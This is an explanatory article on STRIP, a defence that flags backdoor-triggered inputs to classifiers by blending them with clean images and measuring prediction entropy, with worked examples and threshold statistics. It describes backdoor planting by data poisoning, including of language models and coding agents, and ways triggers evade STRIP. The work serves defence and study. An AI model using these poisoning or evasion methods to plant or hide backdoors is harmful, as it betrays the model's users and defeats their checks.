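# Detecting backdoor-triggered inputs with STRIP

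## Backdoored models and the idea behind STRIP

STRIP (STRong Intentional Perturbation) is a test, run alongside a deployed classifier, for inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, word or sound, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects. STRIP makes a number of strongly altered copies of each incoming input (for images, by blending the input with other images), runs them through the model and measures how much the predictions vary. The predictions usually vary a good deal for an ordinary input, so an input is suspect if its predictions barely change.

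Gao, Xu and colleagues presented the method for image classifiers in *STRIP*, at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) in December 2019. A partly overlapping team, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), extended it to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, and a journal version followed in 2022. Both teams write "trojan" for backdoor and "trojaned input" for an input that contains the trigger.

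### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a small mark to some training images, changed those images' labels to the ones an attacker would want, and trained a network on the marked and unmarked images together. The network learned its ordinary task, but it also learned to give marked images the attacker's labels. In their traffic-sign experiment, the mark was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

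A user can end up with a backdoored network without handling poisoned data. Training is expensive, so many users send their data and a model design to an outside service and get trained weights back. Others download a trained model from a public repository and adapt it to their own task. In both cases, someone else may have controlled the entire training process. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new model reached 74.9% accuracy on clean images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger.

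A weaker kind of attacker supplies some of the data but has no access to the training itself. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this partial control, as opposed to full control. Partial control can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a working backdoor at every size, though 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, described poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as a way to hijack coding agents. These models generate text, whereas STRIP tests classifiers,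 but both kinds of model can be backdoored through poisoned training data.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Someone who receives a model from outside normally measures its accuracy on a validation set of labelled samples kept out of training. These samples are clean inputs, meaning they don't contain the trigger, because only the attacker knows what it is. The test therefore never activates the backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, one for every ordered pair of digits. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower.

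NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates backdoors from "availability" attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs. A drop in the standard performance metrics will usually reveal an availability attack, but a competent backdoor attack causes no such drop. Guo and colleagues write that any backdoor attack has to meet two goals. The backdoored model should perform about as well as a benign one on clean test data, and the trigger should work with high probability.

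Several defences inspect a model for backdoors before it is used, with some success. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains a proof that, for certain families of models built on random features, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from a clean one, even given the full network and the training data. STRIP instead checks inputs as they reach the model. The attacker gains nothing from a backdoor until an input with the trigger arrives, and at that point the defender also has the trigger, though without knowing it.

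### Terms for the attack

A triggered input is one to which the attacker has added the trigger. The target class is the class to which the backdoor makes the model assign triggered inputs, such as "speed limit" in the traffic-sign example. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, which is sensible because a correct answer on those would otherwise count as a successful attack.

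Triggers also differ in which classes of input they work on, and this matters more for STRIP than their shape or size. A source-agnostic trigger works on inputs of any class. Gao and colleagues, who use the term "input-agnostic", give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of black-rimmed glasses as one person with high access rights. A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from classes that the attacker chose. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, imagine a face-recognition system that identifies a corrupt administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present, but still identifies everyone else correctly even if they show the same trigger. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, call this a partial backdoor.

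Most defences address source-agnostic backdoors, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) points out. STRIP is one of these defences. A source-specific trigger can escape it because the backdoor then also depends on the rest of the image, which the blending disturbs.

### What STRIP assumes

Gao and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who may have full access to the training data and the model's architecture, run the training, and choose a trigger of any pattern, size and position. The only real restriction is that the trigger is source-agnostic.

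The defender, by contrast, has the deployed model, which takes an input and returns a probability for each class, and a small held-out clean set of trigger-free samples kept for testing. The defender has no triggered samples, does not know what the trigger looks like, and cannot see the model's weights or internal activations. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker who sells or gives away a backdoored model is very unlikely to include the poisoned training data. Without that data, the defender cannot use defences such as activation clustering, which groups training samples by the activations they produce in the network and looks for an unusual group.

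STRIP requires no retraining and does not depend on the model's architecture. The clean samples need no labels, since the test doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct. But the model must return probabilities for all classes, not just the name of the winning class, because STRIP uses the whole output to calculate entropy, its measure of how uncertain the predictions are. The clean samples must also be free of poisoned data. A user who trained on data from the open web, where the poison may have come in, cannot assume that a subset of the same data is clean.

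### The 8 that becomes a 7

Gao and colleagues explain the method with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Acting as the attacker, they chose a square of nine pixels in the bottom-right corner as the trigger, which is a little over 1% of the image, and 7 as the target class. They stamped the square on 600 of the 50,000 training digits, changed the labels of those 600 to 7, and trained a network on the poisoned digits together with clean ones. (They put the number of clean digits at 44,000, although 50,000 less 600 is 49,400.)

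The backdoored network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and assigned 99.86% of triggered digits to class 7. A network that the same team trained without poisoned data reached 98.62% on clean digits, so a buyer comparing the two only on that accuracy would have preferred the backdoored one.

Suppose an image of an 8 arrives with no trigger on it. The defender picks other digits from the held-out clean set, here a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and blends each with the 8, so that every copy shows two overlapping digits. The network gives these copies quite different labels, which is reasonable because each copy is a different, confusing picture and its label depends on which strokes dominate.

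The defender then blends the same 8, now with the square in its corner, with the same four digits. The network labels every copy 7.

Gao and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 randomly drawn digits for each input to check that the result wasn't a fluke of using only four. They tested a 7, a 0 and a 3, each with and without the square. The labels varied for the clean inputs but stayed the same for the triggered ones. Even the clean 7, which the network correctly assigns to the target class, changed labels under blending. A triggered input can be recognized because its label stays the same when the picture around the trigger changes, and the defender can see this without knowing which class is the target.

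### Why a strong trigger gives itself away

A source-agnostic trigger appeals to an attacker because it works on any input. To do so, it has to override the evidence in the rest of the image. Blending changes only the rest of the image, so a trigger strong enough to override any input will tend to override the blending too. The more reliable the attacker makes the trigger, the more consistently the model assigns the blended copies to one class. Gao and colleagues describe this as turning the attacker's strength into a weakness.

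Tang and colleagues provide independent evidence that a trigger's effect does not depend on the object in the picture. They studied how an attacker can evade defences like STRIP and built a new defence in response. They trained backdoored traffic-sign classifiers and then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. The classifiers assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, even when all the poisoned training images had come from a single class.

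This does not quite prove the point, because Tang and colleagues pasted the trigger on at full strength, and blending fades the trigger along with everything else. STRIP needs a trigger that still works when faded, and later work suggests that triggers vary a good deal in this respect. *When the World Lies* (2026) applies the same blending test to world models, which predict how an environment will respond to a controller's actions. It reports the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the test scored the controller's actions, the AUC was 1.00 for a patch trigger but 0.72 for an additive trigger, whose effect had weakened by the time it reached those actions. *IDEA* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes STRIP as a baseline and reports a similar difference.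 STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps for the model with a patch backdoor and at most 16.9% for the others. Both settings differ greatly from the image classifiers for which Gao and colleagues designed the test, but a compact, solid patch like the MNIST square seems easier for STRIP to detect than other triggers.

### Error rates and the meaning of a flag

STRIP flags an input when the model's predictions for it vary too little. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs it flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it misses. A high FRR inconveniences ordinary users, while a high FAR lets attacks through. Lowering one generally raises the other, and Gao and colleagues expect a defender to accept a slightly higher FRR to keep the FAR down.

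The defender can estimate the FRR from clean samples but not the FAR, because measuring the FAR requires triggered inputs, which the defender does not have. Published FARs come from experiments in which the researchers had triggered inputs, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. These FARs measure how often STRIP missed those particular triggers, and the rate for a trigger in the defender's own model, if there is one, may be different.

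A flag is evidence about both the input and the model. A model without a backdoor has no trigger to respond to, so if the input carries a working trigger, the model must have a backdoor. Gao and colleagues conclude from the triggered 8 that the input is triggered and that the model is very likely backdoored. They also write that such constant predictions can only occur when both are true. That seems too strong for a single flag in practice, because at an FRR of 1%, a clean model will also have about one in a hundred of its inputs flagged. If a service receives 10,000 inputs and one of them is triggered, the defender should expect about 100 flags on clean inputs and at most one on the triggered input.

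A single flag is therefore a good reason to withhold the prediction for that input, but it is fairly weak evidence against the model. The evidence is stronger if STRIP flags inputs clearly more often than the chosen FRR would produce, or if the model assigns flagged inputs that look nothing alike to the same class, as it would with a source-agnostic backdoor that has a single target class.

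## Blending the input and computing its entropy

Whether STRIP flags an input depends on a single number, the entropy score, which summarises how the model responds to the blended copies. Gao and colleagues compute it and act on it as follows:

1. Draw N images at random from the held-out clean set.
2. Superimpose each of them on the incoming image, which makes N blended copies.
3. Run the copies through the deployed model, along with the unaltered input.
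4. Compute the Shannon entropy of the model's output for each copy.
5. Average the N entropies to get the entropy score.
6. Flag the input if its score is at or below the threshold.

The unaltered input goes through the model in step 3 only because the user still wants a prediction for it, and its output is not used in the score. Gao and colleagues mostly used 100 blended copies, though fewer can be enough, and they set the threshold from the scores of clean inputs.

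Step 1 draws images regardless of class. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the copies will combine the input with another image of its own class. The model's predictions for these copies tend to have low entropy, which slightly lowers a clean input's score. With two equally common classes, about half the copies would be of this kind, which is a problem for some text classifiers.

### The formula

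The model's output for one copy is a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. Write yₙ(i) for the probability that the model gives to class i on copy n. The entropy of that output, in bits, is

H(yₙ) = −Σᵢ yₙ(i) · log₂ yₙ(i)

where the sum runs over all the classes and a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. The entropy score is the mean over the copies:

score = (1/N) · Σₙ H(yₙ)

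An output that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0. An output split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split evenly among four has 2 bits. The maximum for M classes is log₂ M, reached when every class has the same probability. That is 3.32 bits for the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), and 5.43 bits for the 43 classes of GTSRB (German traffic signs). The score is an average of the copies' entropies, so it can't exceed this maximum either.

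Gao and colleagues call their average a normalised entropy, but they divide only by the number of copies, so the scale still depends on the number of classes. A score of 1 bit is 30% of the maximum for CIFAR-10 and 18% of the maximum for GTSRB. Code that uses natural logarithms produces scores 0.69 times as large as scores in bits, which matters when comparing them with published scores.

Code that computes the entropy needs to handle zero probabilities separately. *Adding New Defenses*, a tutorial for the BackdoorMBTI toolkit of backdoor attacks and defences, uses STRIP as its example, and its code multiplies each probability by its logarithm even when the probability is zero. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times the logarithm of zero gives "not a number", and checking whether that value is below a threshold always returns false. The tutorial's code would therefore pass the input as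 clean. Exact zeros are most likely when the model is extremely confident, as it is on triggered inputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the highest score among 2,000 triggered images was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits, which is about the entropy when one class has all but one part in four billion of the probability. Leaving the zero terms out of the sum avoids the problem.

### A worked example

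This example reuses the handwritten 8 and blends it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, first without the trigger and then with it. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic short, but they follow the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

| Blended with | Output for the clean 8 | Entropy (bits) | Output for the triggered 8 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "5" 0.50, "8" 0.50 | 1.000 | "7" 0.99, "8" 0.01 | 0.081 |
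| 3 | "3" 0.50, "5" 0.25, "8" 0.25 | 1.500 | "7" 0.999, "3" 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0 | "0" 0.75, "8" 0.25 | 0.811 | "7" 0.99, "0" 0.01 | 0.081 |
| 7 | "7" 0.90, "9" 0.10 | 0.469 | "7" 0.999, "9" 0.001 | 0.011 |
| **Score** | | **0.945** | | **0.046** |

For the clean 8 blended with the 0, the entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 bits. The four entropies in that column add up to 3.780, so their mean is 0.945. Any threshold between 0.046 and 0.945 would separate the two inputs.

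### Confidence within copies and disagreement between them

STRIP is based on the idea that a clean input's label changes from copy to copy. The entropy score does not measure this directly, because the formula calculates the entropy of each output separately, without comparing the copies.

Suppose a model assigns four blended copies of an input to four different classes, each with a probability of 1. Each output has an entropy of 0 bits, so the score is 0 bits and STRIP flags the input, even though the four labels all differ. If the defender averages the four outputs first, each class has a probability of one quarter, and the entropy is 2 bits.

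Both quantities appear in descriptions of STRIP. Gao and colleagues describe the randomness of the predicted classes, which sounds like the second, but the formula in both of their papers computes the first. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), which tests a new attack against STRIP, describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction. Anyone comparing entropy values between papers has to check which quantity each one reports.

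An identity connects the two. Write ȳ for the mean of the N outputs. Then

H(ȳ) = (1/N) · Σₙ H(yₙ) + (1/N) · Σₙ D(yₙ‖ȳ)

where D(yₙ‖ȳ) = Σᵢ yₙ(i) · log₂ [yₙ(i) / ȳ(i)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one copy's output lies from the mean output. In words, the entropy of the mean output is the mean entropy plus the mean divergence from the mean output. To prove it, split the logarithm of the ratio in two. The first part gives −H(yₙ) for each copy, which cancels the mean entropy. The second part is −Σᵢ yₙ(i) · log₂ ȳ(i), and averaging it over the copies turns yₙ(i) into ȳ(i), which leaves H(ȳ).

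The divergence term is zero if every copy gets the same output, and it grows as the outputs differ more. For the clean 8 in the table, the entropy of the mean output is 2.398 bits, made up of 0.945 bits of mean entropy and 1.453 bits of divergence. For the triggered 8, the corresponding figures are 0.057, 0.046 and 0.011 bits. STRIP's formula omits the divergence term, which makes up more than half of the clean 8's total.

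STRIP can still work because uncertainty and disagreement usually occur together. A picture of a frog blended with a truck is unlike anything in the training data, and a network will often split its probability between the two classes, which raises the entropy of that copy. The size of this increase varies between models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the mean score of clean inputs was 0.97 bits for one backdoored CIFAR-10 model and 1.11 for another, 0.53 for a GTSRB model, and 0.196 and 0.189 for two MNIST models. An output split 97% to 3% between two classes has an entropy of 0.19 bits, so the MNIST models typically gave one digit nearly all the probability when two digits overlapped, even though the predicted digit changed from one blend to the next. A mean of 0.19 could also come from many copies with very low entropy and a few with high entropy. MNIST was the only one of the three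 datasets on which STRIP missed any triggered inputs in the main experiments.

An overconfident model, one that gives higher probabilities than its accuracy justifies, makes clean and triggered inputs harder to separate by entropy. Triggered inputs already score close to 0 and can't go much lower, so as the model becomes more confident, the clean scores move down towards them. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) reports this effect on CIFAR-10, where triggered images had a much lower mean entropy than clean ones, but many clean images also had low entropy. Flagging only 1% of clean images required a threshold so low that many triggered images scored above it and were missed.

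A wide gap between the two averages therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, since the lowest clean scores limit how high the threshold can be. The clean scores in Gao and colleagues' results also have a long lower tail. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with a mean clean score of 0.97 bits, the lowest score among 2,000 clean images was 0.029. STRIP separated the two groups completely only because the triggered scores were extremely small.

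A defender could also compute the entropy of the mean output, which uses the same N outputs and adds almost no computation. It would be high for a clean input whose blended copies the model confidently assigns to many different classes. It is also more sensitive to occasional trigger failures. If nine copies in ten go to the target class and the tenth goes elsewhere, all with full confidence, the mean entropy is 0 but the entropy of the mean output is 0.47 bits. The error rates that Gao and colleagues report apply to the mean entropy, and a defender who switches to the entropy of the mean output needs a new threshold.

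If a service returns only the winning class, the defender can compute a version of the entropy of the mean output by counting how often each label occurs among the copies and taking the entropy of those shares. This differs from the test Gao and colleagues evaluated, and it discards the confidence information that their score depends on.

### How much of each image goes into the blend

In a linear blend, each pixel of a copy equals a times the input's pixel plus b times the clean image's pixel. The weights a and b determine how much of the trigger remains. Gao and colleagues say they used addWeighted, a function in the image-processing library OpenCV, but their paper does not give the weights. To reproduce their scores exactly, a defender would have to take the weights from the code released with the paper.

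Later reimplementations of STRIP do not provide a clear standard either. TrojanZoo's *input_filtering*, a documentation page for a library of backdoor attacks and defences, lists a default of 0.5 for a parameter called alpha but gives no formula, so the blend could be half of each image or the whole input plus half of the clean image. The documentation of two other libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* and BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, lists no weight. The default number of copies is 64 in TrojanZoo and 20 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Results reported "against STRIP" in two papers may therefore come from noticeably different tests.

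Two simple choices are half-and-half blending, with both weights at 0.5, and plain addition, with both weights at 1. Ordinary 8-bit images store brightness from 0 to 255, so plain addition must also clip larger sums to 255. The two methods affect a trigger quite differently. The table shows the contrast that remains after blending between a white trigger pixel (255) and a neighboring black pixel (0) in the input, assuming the clean image has the same brightness at both places.

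| Brightness of the clean image there | Contrast, half-and-half | Contrast, plain addition and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127.5 | 255 |
| 100 | 127.5 | 155 |
| 200 | 127.5 | 55 |
| 255 | 127.5 | 0 |

Half-and-half blending always halves the trigger's contrast, whereas plain addition leaves the trigger intact where the clean image is black and erases it where the clean image is white. Unlike photographs, MNIST images have reliably dark corners, because the digits are light strokes on a black background and rarely reach the edges of the frame where the corners lie. Plain addition would therefore leave a white square in the corner almost untouched in nearly every copy.

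Dark triggers lose their darkness under plain addition, because a black pixel takes on exactly the value of the clean image's pixel. A pair of black-rimmed glasses would become a glasses-shaped area filled with part of the clean image, though its outline may remain visible.

This helps to explain a limitation that Li and colleagues describe. They say STRIP works if the trigger is in a corner or at least does not overlap too much with the main content of the image. They seem to have in mind images like those in MNIST, where the main content is in the middle and the edges are empty. If the overlap is too large, they say, blending changes the trigger's texture and detection fails. They present this failure as certain, which is probably too strong, since a model may still recognise a trigger whose texture has changed. But an attacker who can place the trigger anywhere could put it where the blending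 images are busiest.

Plain addition can also cause overflow errors. OpenCV's tutorial *Arithmetic Operations on Images* shows that OpenCV adds 250 and 10 to get 255, whereas the numerical library NumPy wraps around and gets 4. With wrapping, when a trigger's white and black pixels are each added to a clean pixel of brightness 100, the results are 99 and 100. The trigger almost disappears, and the program reports no error.

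Many pipelines subtract a fixed mean from each image before passing it to the network. If the blending weights add up to 1, the defender can blend before or after this step and get the same result, but if both weights are 1, blending after subtraction subtracts the mean twice. It is safer to blend and clip the original pixels, then preprocess the blended copy like any other image.

### Why the defender blends in whole images

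The input does not have to be blended with another image. Gao and colleagues say other disturbances are possible, and the code in BackdoorMBTI's tutorial adds random noise to each pixel instead. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so it is very strong if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and barely noticeable if they run from 0 to 255.

Blending in a whole image has an advantage over adding noise because the image contains shapes and textures that the model may associate with particular classes. Each copy then contains evidence for at least two classes, one of which changes with each image drawn. With moderate noise, a good classifier may still recognise the object, so a clean input would keep a low entropy. Stronger noise covers the trigger as well as the object. It may also push all the copies towards the same wrong class, because random noise patterns look much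 alike, and a clean input would again have low entropy.

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, used 300 clean images to compute one faint pattern, a universal adversarial perturbation, that changes the model's label for most images when added to them. Their test adds the pattern to an incoming image and flags the image if its label stays the same. This takes two predictions per input, whereas STRIP needs one for each blended copy plus one for the original. The test detected 99.63% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 99.76% on CIFAR-10 and 99.91% on GTSRB.

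Xue and colleagues also tried patterns computed separately for each image, but these worked less well. They explain that such a pattern is designed to move the model away from the image's current label, which for a triggered image is the target class, so the pattern would work against the trigger. The same concern applies to STRIP, where a useful disturbance has to disrupt the rest of the picture and leave the trigger intact. An image drawn without reference to the input is at least not designed to disrupt the trigger.

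Computing the universal pattern usually requires the model's gradients, which STRIP does not need. The rule also flags every clean image whose label stays the same when the pattern is added, and it has no threshold to adjust.

The blending images do not need to come from the model's own task. In their second paper, Gao and colleagues blended a CIFAR-10 model's inputs with GTSRB traffic signs, and a GTSRB model's inputs with CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs on each model, making 100 blended copies of each input. In both cases, every clean input had higher entropy than every triggered one, so a suitable threshold separated them without error. They argue that the test only needs a strong disturbance and that its source matters little.

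The clean scores also changed little. For the GTSRB model, the threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs was 0.0833 bits when they were blended with CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.081 bits with traffic signs in the earlier paper. The two papers calculated their thresholds slightly differently, so the values may be close partly by chance. Both datasets also consist of colour images measuring 32 by 32 pixels. Nearly blank pictures would presumably work much worse, because they would disturb the input very little.

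This result is useful to a defender who suspects the training data, because blending images from an unrelated collection are much less likely to contain the attacker's trigger. If a blending image did contain it, the model could assign the blended copy to the target class whatever the input was, which would lower the scores of clean inputs. To set the threshold, the defender still needs some trustworthy inputs of the kind the model will receive, because the threshold has to reflect how the model behaves on them.

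### Blends that are too weak or too strong

If the input has weight 0.95 and the clean image has weight 0.05, each blended copy is almost identical to the input. The model classifies the copies of a clean input about as confidently as the original, so clean and triggered inputs both have entropy close to 0 and STRIP can't distinguish them.

With a at 0.05, each copy is almost identical to the clean image. A white square on black has a contrast of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, which few models will respond to. The model now assigns each copy to the class of the clean image, whether or not the input was triggered. Since the model is confident about those images, the mean entropy is low again for both groups, even though the labels vary from copy to copy. (The entropy of the mean output would be high for both groups, and equally useless.)

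Useful weights lie somewhere between these extremes, where blending makes the model uncertain about a clean input but the trigger still determines the prediction for a triggered one. The trigger can fail in some copies without escaping detection. Suppose that a copy in which the trigger works has an entropy of 0 and that a copy in which it fails behaves like a copy of a clean input. A triggered input's score is then the mean clean score multiplied by the share of copies in which the trigger fails. In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the small trigger, the mean clean score was 0.97 bits and the threshold at a 1% FRR was 0.28 bits, so STRIP would still flag a triggered input if the trigger failed in up to about 29% of the copies. This limit is lower when the model is more confident about clean blends. For the MNIST square, with a mean of 0.196 and a threshold of 0.026, it would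 be about 13%.

Xue and colleagues suggest that blending may accidentally break the trigger, giving the triggered input an entropy similar to a clean one's. By the calculation above, a few such accidents among 100 copies would do little harm. A trigger that blending routinely breaks is a greater danger. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) tested STRIP on classifiers that distinguish real faces from fake ones, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each attack. After blending, the classifiers still responded to triggers that earlier attacks had placed directly in the pixels. But the study's own triggers, which change a face through an image generator's internal representation, produced entropy scores that largely overlapped with the clean ones and were sometimes higher. Blending can also make a faint trigger too weak to work, though a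 model's response to a faded trigger depends on how the attacker trained it.

The defender can test blending weights only on clean inputs, because they have no triggered ones. They can compute the entropy scores of some clean inputs at several weights and reject any weight at which many scores are close to 0. Giving the input a larger share of the blend preserves more of the trigger's contrast, so it makes sense to use the largest share that still keeps nearly all the clean scores well above 0.

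## Setting the threshold from clean data

STRIP flags an input if its entropy score falls below a threshold. Without triggered inputs to help set that threshold, the defender chooses what share of clean inputs they are willing to flag, called the false rejection rate (FRR). They then score a set of clean samples and pick the value that this share of the scores falls below. Gao and colleagues picked this value differently in their two papers, and the choice of method matters most at the low FRRs that defenders usually want.

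### Fitting a normal curve

In their first paper, Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The defender computes the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores and takes the percentile of the matching normal curve that equals the chosen FRR:

threshold = mean + z × standard deviation

Here z is −2.05 for an FRR of 2%, −2.33 for 1% and −2.58 for 0.5%. The table shows the results of this formula for the published means and standard deviations at an FRR of 1%.

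| Model and trigger | Mean | Standard deviation | Formula | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| GTSRB | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0235 |

The differences are small enough to come from rounding, except for one published threshold. For the heart-shaped trigger at 2%, the formula gives 0.043 but the paper has 0.055, which is what the formula gives at 3%.

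For the MNIST square, an FRR of 0.05% gives a threshold of 0.196 − 3.29 × 0.074, or about −0.05 bits. Entropy scores are never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing. Gao and colleagues noticed this and left that setting out of their evaluation. The fitted curve reaches zero at an FRR of about 0.4%, so the method can't be used on that model with a lower target FRR.

A normal curve fitted to the entropy scores can give a poor threshold even when it appears to match the histogram well. The curve extends without limit in both directions, but entropy can't go below zero. The mean and standard deviation mostly describe the middle of the distribution, while the threshold lies in the lowest 1%, where the bound at zero has the most effect.

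How poorly a normal curve fits depends on how close the clean scores are to zero. For the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, the fit looks fine. The lowest clean score, 0.029 bits, is about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal curve would put one or two scores in 2,000 at least that low. The fit is worse for one of the speech-command models in the second paper. Its thresholds, taken from sorted scores, were 0.096 bits at 5% and 0.066 at 3%. A normal curve through those two points would give 0.011 at 1% and −0.020 at 0.5%, whereas the sorted scores gave 0.036 and 0.019. The real scores bunch up above zero, so a defender who trusted the curve would have set the threshold too low and missed triggered inputs.

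### Sorting the scores

In the second paper, Gao and colleagues stop using the normal curve. The defender sorts the clean scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score whose rank gives the chosen FRR. With 2,000 clean samples, that is the 20th lowest score for an FRR of 1% and the 10th lowest for 0.5%. The threshold can't be negative, and the shape of the distribution no longer matters.

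The paper also lists thresholds for an FRR of 0%, which are the lowest clean scores. The 0% holds only for the samples used to set the threshold, since a new clean input may well score lower than all of them.

Neither procedure controls the false acceptance rate (FAR). In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted STRIP to semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a road scene. They computed an entropy for each pixel, combined these into one score per image, and set the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores. In tests on 250 clean and 250 triggered images, STRIP caught between 2% and 11% of the triggered ones, depending on the attack. The AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52, so no other threshold would have helped much. A defender could not have detected this failure from the clean scores alone, because a threshold can reject the intended share of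 clean inputs even when STRIP can't tell them from triggered ones.

### How far the real FRR can be from the target

The sorting procedure works because, if a new clean input comes from the same source as the 2,000 clean samples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 2,001 positions among theirs. The chance that it is at or below the 20th lowest is therefore 20/2,001, just under 1%. This holds for any model and any distribution of scores, though exact ties complicate it.

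Statisticians know this method as conformal outlier detection. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write it as a p-value. For n clean samples, and low scores as the suspicious ones,

p = (1 + number of clean samples scoring at or below the new input) / (n + 1)

If a defender flags every input with p at or below 1%, the probability of flagging a clean input is at most 1%. With 2,000 samples, this rule differs from the previous one only when a new score equals the threshold. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a defender needs at least 99 clean samples to flag anything at a 1% target, and 199 at 0.5%.

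The 1% in this guarantee is an average over all the clean sets the defender might have collected, but a deployed test relies on only one. If that set's lowest scores happen to be a little high, the threshold will be too high for every input that follows. Bates and colleagues show that the real FRR for a single clean set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the rank of the score used as the threshold. The table shows the consequences for a 1% target.

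| Clean samples | Rank used | Standard deviation of the real FRR (percentage points) | Range covering 95% of clean sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd lowest | 0.70 | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 500 | 5th lowest | 0.44 | 0.33% to 2.04% |
| 2,000 | 20th lowest | 0.22 | 0.61% to 1.48% |
| 10,000 | 100th lowest | 0.10 | 0.81% to 1.20% |

With 200 samples, there is about a 9% chance that the real FRR is over 2%, twice the target. Small clean sets are common in this field. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) assumes a clean set of 250 to 2,000 samples for CIFAR-10. A larger set may be hard to get if every sample has to come from a trusted source.

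The normal fit has less sampling error because it uses all the scores, not just the few lowest. If the scores are normal, the standard deviation of the real FRR is about 0.11 percentage points with 2,000 samples and 0.36 with 200, roughly half the figures in the table. So the fit may be worth using when the clean set is small and its scores are well above zero. With 2,000 samples or more, the sorted scores seem better, since the sampling error is tolerable and the error from fitting the wrong curve doesn't shrink with more data.

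A defender who needs the FRR to stay under a limit can use a lower rank. With 2,000 samples, the 14th lowest score keeps the real FRR at or below 1% for more than 90% of clean sets. With 200 samples, even the lowest score does so for only 87% of clean sets, and reaching 90% takes 230 samples. Using a lower rank lowers the threshold, which may raise the FAR. Bates and colleagues also construct corrected p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously, but STRIP uses only one threshold, so a lower rank is enough.

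Sampling error also affects how to interpret the number of flags. At a service that receives 10,000 inputs a day, a 1% target corresponds to 100 flags a day. With a clean set of 2,000, a steady 140 a day from the first day would be unremarkable, because the threshold may simply be a little high. But if the count jumps from a steady 100 to 140, something about the inputs has probably changed, because the threshold is the same on both days and chance alone moves the daily count by only about 10 either way.

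### A few clean texts with very low scores

Gao and colleagues found a different problem with a model that sorts consumer complaints about financial products into ten categories. They had planted ten triggers, each with its own target class. For some of the triggers, the FAR rose sharply when they set the FRR to 1% or 0.5%. They traced this to a few clean texts with extremely low entropy that lowered the threshold. At an FRR of 5%, the FAR was below 3% for all ten triggers.

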